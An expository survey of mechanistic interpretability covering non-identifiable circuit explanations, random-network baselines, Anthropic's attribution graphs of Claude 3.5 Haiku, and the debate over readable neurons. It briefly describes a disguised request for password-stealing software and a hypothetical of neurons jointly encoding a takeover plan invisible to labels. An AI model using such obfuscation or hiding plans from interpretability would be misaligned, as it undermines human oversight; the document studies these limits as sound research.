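In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicting explanations in networks small enough for a computer to list the possible ones. Their first network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is true. XOR can be built from simpler logical operations in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true and the second false, or the second true and the first false.

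They first tried finding a circuit and then working out what its parts do. They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that compute XOR without error. To interpret each neuron as a logical operation, they split its activations into low values (false) and high values (true). Some neurons can be split in more than one way. For example, a neuron that adds the two inputs has activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible input pairs. A split between 0 and 1 makes it an OR, and a split between 1 and 2 makes it an AND. An interpretation counted only if each neuron's value followed from the values of the neurons before it. Even so, the circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

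They then tried the opposite strategy, which starts with an algorithm and uses swaps to search for it in the network. Both XOR algorithms they tested reached an IIA of 100%, and the two algorithms together had 159 different mappings to the network's neurons.

Some of these explanations don't really conflict. A circuit and the same circuit with a superfluous neuron can count as two explanations. A variable can also have two correct locations if one layer computes it and the next passes it on, although Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two places as a conflict. But neither point explains why two different algorithms both pass a test that is supposed to tell algorithms apart.

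Larger networks had more explanations. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, increasing the number of neurons in each hidden layer from two to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because it left less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off after four operations.

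Méloux and colleagues could not list every explanation of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few small layers alone. They acknowledge that the networks they studied are very different from large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

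These mappings assign variables to whole neurons. Distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activations, is more flexible, and the definition of causal abstraction allows mappings that are more flexible still. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They prove that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves it, at least for swaps between real inputs, under five assumptions:

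1. The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long, as texts do.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions suggest how such a mapping can work. Each input produces different activations, so the mapping can identify the input and look up what the algorithm would do with it. There are also always some activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. In the small maximum-finding network, one swap between the inputs (5, 3) and (1, 4) refuted the hypothesis that the network selects the larger number, because the output was 5.5 and the hypothesis predicted 3. A flexible enough mapping could turn the swapped values into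 hidden values that add up to 6, so the network would output 3 and the false hypothesis would pass the test.

Researchers may be unable to find such mappings even though they provably exist, so Sutter and colleagues trained some, using a second, reversible neural network as the mapping. They first used a task from the original tests of distributed alignment search, in which the network compares two pairs of objects. With linear mappings, the natural algorithm fitted much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network keeps the intermediate results. With non-linear mappings, it fitted almost perfectly at every layer, so the fit no longer indicated where those results are kept. The IIA was above 80% even for networks with random weights.

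The second task was to identify the indirect object in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks the right one. With non-linear mappings, it reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size, although these models cannot do the task. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so these results show that the problem also occurs in cases the theorem does not cover.

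The mappings had limits. An algorithm that starts by copying the first object stayed at about 50% on the first task, apparently because the mapping network was too small. On the second task, IIA was low when the test sentences contained names that were not in the mapping's training data. Testing with new names is therefore a useful way to distinguish a mapping that has found a real variable from a memorised table, since only the table should fail.

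An algorithm can fail the test if the mapping is restricted to linear functions, such as rotations. A rotation treats every input the same way, so it cannot store a separate answer for each one. A rotation of a layer with 16 activations has only 120 adjustable quantities. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of the linear mapping rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complex non-linear mapping scored near 100% from the start of training.

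Allowing only linear mappings assumes that the network represents each variable along directions in activation space. Suppose two activations represent "true" as (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and "false" as (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No single direction separates true from false, so a search for one would fail and researchers might reject a correct algorithm. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found non-linear representations. They recommend linear mappings when researchers have an independent reason to expect linear representations. Otherwise researchers must weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, and nobody has a principled rule for doing so. They say the Pythia results incline them towards the linear view, but admit they cannot justify this formally.

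### A direction that works but is normally dormant

Even a mapping that uses a single direction can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that returns its input unchanged. The network turns the input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The first value does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output.

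With 3 as the base and 7 as the source, the hidden values are (3, 0, 3) and (7, 0, 7). Swapping the activations only along the diagonal direction between the first and second values changes the base's hidden values to (5, 2, 3). The output is then 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, the same as if the swap had replaced the input, but the third value is still 3. The output changed because the difference in the first value, which normally doesn't affect the output, activated the dormant second value.

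Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that represents the order of the two names, first in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, then in the residual stream, the running total of the components' outputs. For each direction, they measured how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, then repeated the swap after removing the part of the direction that cannot affect later computation.

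| What they swapped | Average reduction in preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% |
| The direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

A reduction above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. The direction in the MLP layer had a much larger effect than the whole layer, which is strange if the layer normally uses that direction. Most of the effect also disappeared when the disconnected part was removed. The direction in the residual stream passed this check. MLP layers offer many opportunities for such illusions. This one has 3,072 activations but passes only 768 numbers to the rest of the model, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output.

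The distinction between a real direction and an illusory one is less clear in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues note that if we rotate its hidden values so that the diagonal becomes an axis, that axis carries the input to the output, and the other two axes are a disconnected direction and a dormant one. So the toy network is itself an example of non-identifiability. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the activations of different components, so we have better reason to call the direction in the MLP layer illusory.

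In 2024 Wu, Geiger and other researchers who had worked on distributed alignment search published a reply. According to Méloux and colleagues' summary, one of its arguments was that an explanation found by the search is still useful because people can use it to predict and manipulate the model. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to control the output. But it does not justify concluding that GPT-2 normally gets the order of the names from this MLP layer, since replacing the whole layer's activations has little effect.

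### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared predictive by chance.

The equivalent in AI is a convincing explanation of a network that has learned nothing because its weights are random, such as an untrained Pythia model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other examples, including a result from Heap and colleagues (2025) that sparse autoencoders find apparently interpretable features in untrained transformers.

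The paper's remedy is to compare the trained network with random ones:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record the score T, such as the accuracy of a probe or the faithfulness of a circuit.
2. Give the same architecture new random weights, apply the method again and record the score. Repeat this B times.
3. Calculate p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1).

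A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If all the random networks score 100%, as the untrained Pythia models did with non-linear mappings, p is 1.

The paper applies the test to three sets of probes, each with 100 random networks. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT judged whether a film review was positive much better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in the random networks. When the probes identified parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than their random counterparts. The third set of probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in a small Pythia model. Here the random networks kept the trained model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token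 before the first layer. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones.

These probes found information that was already in the input. The words of a review reveal whether it is positive, and enough of this information survives a pass through random layers for a probe to recover it. The probes' success therefore doesn't show that the network computed whether a review was positive.

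Comparison with random networks is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. It can reveal that a method would produce an explanation for any network, but it cannot decide between competing explanations that both fit the trained network. In that case, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that passes the test. For the network with units A and B, if only the first test were available, researchers would report that either unit is sufficient and that the evidence does not show whether the network relies on one or both.

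### Equivalent explanations across networks

If many explanations fit a network, it helps to know when two of them are really the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They use this definition to test whether two networks share an explanation, without having to identify it.

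The method compares two networks by making variants of each, changing only components outside its circuit, which should leave the explanation intact. It then checks whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. Closeness is measured by how well a linear function can convert one set of activations into the other. The networks score 0 if the network's own variant is always closer, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, in which case the two networks are indistinguishable by this measure.

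Sun and Toneva tested this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count to find duplicates, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm scored 0.01. The score therefore reflects degrees of similarity, even though all the networks do the same task with at least 96% accuracy.

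The average score on the indirect-object task was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. If the result holds more widely, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a large one.

The method still has some of the earlier problems. To make variants of a language model, researchers must already know which components lie outside the circuit, but the XOR experiments suggest there may be many circuits to choose from. The measure of resemblance is also linear, so it could miss a similarity between networks that represent the same variable in different non-linear ways.

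### Stating the assumptions

Researchers can also accept that tests alone cannot establish a mechanism, and state what else they are assuming. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, borrow this norm from econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect have to state the assumptions that let them infer it from the data. They want mechanistic interpretability papers to state whether a claim is causal, explain how the evidence identifies the cause, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and say how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

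Activation patching relies on three assumptions. The components must account for all the causal paths, the patch must not activate a dormant path, and the output measure must capture the behaviour in question. The network with units A and B shows how the first can fail, and the illusion in GPT-2 shows how the second can. An auditor who patches the neighbourhood estimate in the loan network, for instance, would have to state the assumption that the network has no other copy of the estimate.

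Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found none with a section on such assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four not at all. Five treated a good score, such as high faithfulness, as evidence of a cause without saying why, and three partly did so. The other two, including the paper by Makelov and colleagues, kept the score separate from the causal claim, and both were critiques of existing methods.

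The audit is weak evidence about the field. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person classified them. In a larger audit of 30 papers, two people again found no dedicated section, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which are unlikely to reveal one. Their judgments of how fully each paper disclosed its assumptions matched for only 57% of the papers. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts, because the illusion in GPT-2 shows that an unstated assumption can be false.

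### When a user needs a unique explanation

The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues use this example to ask whether uniqueness matters. If people want an explanation only to predict or control a network, they can perhaps accept any explanation that lets them do so reliably.

This works as long as the rivals agree on the cases that matter. Suppose auditors have tested the loan network only on applicants whose neighbourhood estimate n is 0 or 0.05. Two formulas fit everything they have seen:

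score = 0.6 − debt/income − 2n

score = 0.6 − debt/income − 40n²

For the applicant whom the bank refused, with a debt-to-income ratio of 0.4 and n of 0.15, the formulas give −0.1 and −0.7. Both predict a refusal, so the auditors don't need to know which is right. For an applicant with a ratio of 0.3 and n of 0.1, the formulas give 0.1 and −0.1, so they predict opposite decisions. Auditors who kept only the first formula would be more confident of an approval than their evidence justifies. If they kept both, they would know to test this case.

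The auditors also do not need a unique formula to conclude that the network penalises applicants for their neighbourhood, because both formulas include that penalty. But an engineer who wants to change the network may need to know more than someone who only wants to predict its decisions. In the network with units A and B, the explanation that A alone passes on the input predicts every output correctly. Yet if the engineer relies on this explanation and removes A to stop the input from being passed on, the output stays the same.

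## How much of a large language model current explanations capture

Researchers have to propose an algorithm or a circuit before they can test it. They could guess how GPT-2 small might add three numbers, but nobody has a plausible algorithm for most of what a large language model does. Since 2023, many researchers have therefore searched for the parts of the computation automatically. They train a second, more readable network to imitate the model, study the imitation, and check their findings on the original.

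### Splitting activations into features

Individual neurons are hard to describe because many respond to things that appear to have nothing in common. One neuron in the image network InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread", so neuron 1 on its own is ambiguous. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 such pairs, so it could represent a great many concepts this way, provided that only a few are present at once.

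A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It is a small network that reads the activations of one layer, x, and has many more hidden units than that layer has neurons. It computes

a = f(W₁x + b)

x̂ = W₂a

where f sets low values to zero. Each number in a is the strength of one feature, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild the original activations from the features. In a common version, training reduces

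‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. If the three neurons have activations of 0.9, 1.1 and 0, the autoencoder might represent them with the "cat" feature at a strength of 1. That reconstructs the activations as 1, 1 and 0, leaving differences of −0.1 and 0.1 unexplained.

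People or other AI models name each feature after the texts that activate it, but the names can oversimplify what the feature responds to. Astral Codex Ten reports that a feature labelled "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. It also reports that different teams produced different maps of the same model.

### A readable stand-in for the network

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how the network computes the next activations from them. A transcoder models that step for an MLP layer. It predicts the layer's output from its input, also using a small number of active features, so it can replace the layer.

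Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the version that Anthropic uses to study its Claude models. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The imitation of layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all layers up to that point:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(k→ℓ) a(k), for k = 1 to ℓ

Cross-layer transcoders make explanations shorter. For a model given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer.

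Substituting the transcoder for all the MLP layers gives a replacement model, which keeps the original's attention heads. Small errors in one layer change the input to the next, so the replacement model can drift away from the original. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a corrected version:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record how much each attention head attends to each position, and the factors that the model uses to rescale its activations.
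2. Hold these values fixed in the replacement model.
3. At every layer and position, add an error term equal to the MLP's real output minus the transcoder's imitation of it.

On this prompt, the corrected version now has exactly the same activations and output as the original. Because so much is fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is also a simple product, its activation times a weight:

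A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

The total input to feature t is the sum of these effects. An attribution graph draws them as arrows between nodes, which are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible next words. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a pruning step deletes those with little influence on the output. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and cuts the explained share of behaviour by 20%. The researchers then group similar features by hand. Anthropic released software for making these graphs on open models in May 2025. Its announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), describes the graphs as "(partially)" showing the steps a model took.

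### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), uses the method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model, in a variety of contexts. Addition is one of the easiest behaviours to check. There are only 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, so Ameisen and colleagues could chart exactly which sums activated each feature.

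Their graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" starts with features that represent each number in several ways, including its last digit and its approximate size. On the last-digit path, a feature responds to a number ending in 6 being added to one ending in 9, and it activates features for sums that end in 5. Two parallel paths, one less precise than the other, estimate the total and lead to features for sums of about 92. Near the end, the estimate and the last digit together activate a feature for sums ending in 95, and the model answers 95.

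A short proof shows that the network needs an intermediate step like the feature for "6 plus 9". A feature adds up what it receives from the two numbers and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose a feature detected sums of 5 in a single step. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. The feature's totals for these two sums add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs of sums have 1 and 2 as first numbers and 3 and 4 as second numbers. So the feature must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and neither equals 5. An intermediate step that recognises particular combinations of digits avoids this problem.

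To check the graph, the researchers multiplied the activations of one group of features in Haiku itself by −1, kept the attention patterns fixed, and measured the effects on later groups and on the answer. When they did this to the features for "ends in 6", the whole last-digit path weakened but the size estimate remained, and the model answered 98. When they did it to the features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers, the estimate weakened and the last-digit path remained.

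The answer 98 would make sense if the model had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By that logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. Both changes altered the last digit and left the tens digit alone, which supports the graph as an account of which information travels along which path. However, the graph didn't predict what the new last digit would be. The test is also a stronger intervention than ablation, because it makes these features negative, which they never are in normal use.

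Even for addition, the researchers mislabelled features when they looked only at ordinary text. They thought the "6 plus 9" feature detected any sum ending in 5, and found the mistake only when they looked at the full chart of 10,000 sums. No such chart exists for features that seem to concern harmful requests or unfamiliar people, so errors in those labels are harder to find.

### What the graphs leave out

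How much remains unexplained depends on the model. Ameisen and colleagues trained their largest transcoders on Haiku and on a small 18-layer research model.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The transcoder for Haiku had three times as many features and almost twice the error. Without error terms, the replacement model for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of cases. The researchers measured this on prompts where the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%, to exclude tokens that are easy to predict. The match rate is presumably higher on ordinary text, but the easy tokens least need explaining.

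When researchers add error terms, the mismatch becomes part of the graph. An error term influences other parts of the graph, but nothing in the graph explains where it comes from. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the graph is free of these unexplained influences. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes that comes from features or words rather than error terms, with more weight on influential nodes. The stricter replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. If error terms supply 20% of the input at every step, a path with two steps keeps only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of its influence.

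For one example prompt, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the output started in error terms. With single-layer transcoders, completeness was almost the same at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37, probably because errors can enter at more points in their longer chains. Pruning also lowers completeness. In a graph for an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 after the default setting reduced the graph to 55 nodes.

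The simplified diagrams that most readers see omit still more. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as features that recognise a maths problem. An auditor therefore can't apply a full graph's scores to the diagram drawn from it.

Errors can also be concentrated where an explanation matters most. In one example, someone disguises a request for password-stealing software with odd spelling and capital letters, and the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words are error terms, so the graph can't show what led to the refusal. The researchers think this is unsurprising, because the transcoder was trained on little text of this kind.

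Another large omission is why an attention head attends to a particular position. The graphs show only what information the head moved. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph correctly attributes this to the earlier "Sally", but leaves out how the induction head found it, by attending to the token that had followed "Aunt" before. Similarly, when the model answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "B", the graph does not show how it identified 1945 as the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the method to explain attention patterns through pairs of interacting features, and adds the results to the graphs.

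The graphs also show only active features, although an explanation can depend on a feature being inactive. In Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default for unfamiliar names, and features for well-known people suppress them. The researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" to find this, because a graph of the Jordan prompt alone would not have included the suppressed features.

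Anthropic's graphs gave satisfying insight for only about 25% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas, a collection of notes on AI research. This figure depends on what researchers found satisfying, so it is closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness and can't be compared with the others. It does suggest that the published examples are better than what a user would get from a random prompt. Ameisen and colleagues partly confirm this, writing that they focused on cases where leaving attention unexplained did little harm.

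### Why an exact match on one prompt proves little

The error terms guarantee that the corrected model gives the same output as the original, however bad the transcoder is. Even a transcoder that always returned zero would produce a match, because the error terms would then contain the entire output of every MLP layer. The match is therefore not evidence that the features are right.

The simplified loan formula, 0.5 − debt/income, ignores differences between neighbourhoods. It gives the refused applicant 0.1 where the network gives −0.1, and adding an error term of −0.2 makes the two agree exactly. For an applicant with the same debt-to-income ratio from a neighbourhood where the estimate of unpaid loans is 0.05 instead of 0.15, the network gives 0.1 and approves the loan, but the formula with the old error term still gives −0.1. Researchers could make the formula match again by calculating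 a new error term, which would be zero. They still wouldn't learn that the network uses the neighbourhood, because the error term includes the neighbourhood's whole effect without identifying where it comes from.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and becomes less accurate further away. To measure how quickly the corrected model diverges from the original, they made the same changes to the activations of both. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably from layer to layer. In a separate test of individual features, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original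 model. The graphs are thus a reasonable guide to which features matter to each other, but they poorly predict the exact effect of a change many layers later.

The tests of individual explanations are also lenient. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once and checked whether the effects went in the expected direction. They often tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. A graph implies much more detailed predictions than these experiments test.

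A graph for one prompt may also include features that play no part in a similar prompt, even when the answer is the same. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became more specialised as the transcoder grew.

The transcoder's structure can introduce errors. In the Copenhagen example, the single-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version leaves out this interaction, so its shorter explanation is less faithful if the original model works that way.

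### Training networks that are easier to explain

Researchers can avoid the imitation by training a network to have simple circuits from the start. OpenAI pursued this idea in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025). In a weight-sparse network, most weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. This leaves far fewer paths to follow when tracing a computation backwards. A million two-step paths lead into each neuron if every neuron takes input from 1,000 others, but only 100 if every neuron takes input from 10.

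A circuit in a sparse network is part of the model that actually runs, so the explanation needs no transcoder and no error terms. The approach follows Rudin's advice to build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. But a network with fewer connections can compute fewer things, so it has to be larger or perform worse. The approach also doesn't explain models that people already use. A clear circuit for some task in a sparse network gives researchers only a hypothesis about how Claude does the same task, which they would have to test on Claude.

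### Whether ordinary neurons are readable after all

Transcoders would also be less necessary if the neurons of ordinary models turned out to be readable. In 2025 the evidence on this was mixed. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did substantially better than raw neurons on all their measures. But Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026) that a description using MLP neurons can be as sparse as one using sparse autoencoders. They trace circuits directly through the neurons, which avoids reconstruction error because the neurons are part of the model itself.

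In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who led the study of curve detectors in InceptionV1 and now works at the company Goodfire, argued much more broadly in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence for superposition. He looked again at the neuron that responds to cats and cars and concluded that it detects a V shape, which cat faces and car fronts share. He thinks that most neurons with apparently unrelated functions developed them gradually from a single one. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

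Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, while 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the cutoff below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one job.

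Newspapers and blogs compare the 90% with 1.7%, a figure from a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI. As thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, the two figures aren't directly comparable because the earlier project studied a different model, GPT-2 XL. The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison, in which Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL. That is still a large increase, but the standard for success may have changed along with the tools.

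Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed, according to IBTimes UK's report *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. His objection is reasonable because a broad enough description can fit almost anything. "Detects a V shape" avoids this problem only if it also predicts new cases. Some evidence suggests it does, since the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

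A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), applies this kind of test to many neurons. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and a second model used them to predict when the neurons would fire. Given a neuron's description, the second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Its predictions of the neuron's strong activations also repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it. The 95% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to rule out. Distinguishing activating passages from others on almost the same subject would be a harder test. The repair is better evidence, since it depends on what the neuron does for the model. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons have multiple unrelated functions.

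A neuron's effect on the output can be clearer than what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that makes the word "John" more likely, both for questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention John. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. The paper also reports that a single fact usually depends on many neurons, though most of them represent something related to the fact.

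A model with readable neurons may still be too large to explain. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of certain neuron activations for each token, set the rest to zero, and found that the model's loss rose by just 2.9%. Their model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons, and they left untouched one block that every token uses. In the pseudonymous post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculates that counting this block raises the share to about 18%. inneratom-ai also tested 23 open models, holding the rise in loss at 2.9%. Among the ordinary ones, which use all their neurons for every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them.

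| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Nobody has formally reviewed these results, and they measure how many neurons a model needs, not how readable each one is. But they show that good labels for neurons would still fall far short of an explanation. If each neuron that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token had a ten-word label, the list would run to almost three million words. Researchers would still have to prune and group the neurons, as they do with transcoder features, and measure what they lost by doing so.

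Nanda also doubts that labels for individual neurons could ever guarantee a complete picture. In the Hindustan Times article, he imagines that a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Correct labels for both neurons would not reveal the plan. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) still lists incompleteness among the field's open problems, along with how faithfully a proxy such as a replacement model represents the original.

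## What explanations have shown about robustness

A network is robust if it still behaves well on unusual, shifted or deliberately chosen inputs. An explanation could predict a failure, help engineers repair one, help them build a network that generalises better, or support a guarantee about the network's behaviour. Evidence that an explanation can do one of these is not evidence that it can do the others. A bank that learns how its network uses postcodes can predict some bad decisions without knowing how to prevent them, and repairing one fault does not guarantee that the network has no others.

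In each case, the explanation must also achieve something that ordinary testing and retraining would not have achieved as easily, and it may not. In their survey of whether understanding models makes them safer, Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are adequate for the serious failures that external testing handles badly.

### Predicting failures from features

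Some of the best-known predictions concern image classifiers. "Activation Atlases", published in 2019 by researchers at Google and OpenAI, mapped what a classifier represents at one layer. The researchers collected the layer's activations on a large number of pictures, placed similar activations close together, and generated an image for each region of the map to show what it responds to. The map also showed which regions favour one label over another. One region that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" looked partly like a baseball, perhaps because red stitching on white leather resembles a shark's gums and teeth. The researchers predicted that adding a baseball to a picture of a grey whale would make the classifier label it a great white shark, and it did.

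OpenAI's 2021 study of CLIP's multimodal neurons, which respond to both images and text, used similar reasoning. One neuron responded to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs. When the researchers pasted dollar signs over a photograph of a poodle, the model labelled it a piggy bank, much as a paper label had made it misclassify an apple.

Someone testing the classifier without looking inside it would have had little reason to try a baseball, so the atlas was probably needed to find that failure. The case that examining CLIP's neurons was needed is weaker, because anyone who knew that CLIP had learned from pictures paired with text might have thought of writing a misleading word on an object.

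GPT-2 small made more mistakes when the text mentioned Mary a second time, as researchers had expected from the indirect-object circuit. But the model still gave the right name the higher probability in most of these cases, so researchers could not tell from the explanation which ones would fail.

These studies show that explanations can lead people to real failures, but not how often, or how much faster than testing. In a fair test, researchers would write down their predictions in advance, and a second team would spend the same time looking for failures without the explanation. These studies did not make that comparison.

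### Repairing a classifier that relied on gender

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier with a deliberate fault and then tried to repair it. The classifier took the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, as input. From Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies, they used only those of male professors and female nurses for training, so gender predicted profession perfectly. Testing on more biographies of the same kind could not have revealed the fault, because a classifier that relied on gender would classify them all correctly.

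Their method, SHIFT, works as follows:

1. Split the model's activations into features with sparse autoencoders, and keep an error term for whatever the autoencoders miss.
2. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's error on the training data, and keep the influential ones.
3. Have a person look at the texts that activate each of these features and the words it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
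4. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
5. If necessary, train the classifier again on the same data.

The effect of a feature with activation a is the change in the error m when a becomes zero. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimate the change from the gradient:

m(a = 0) − m(a) ≈ −a × (∂m/∂a)

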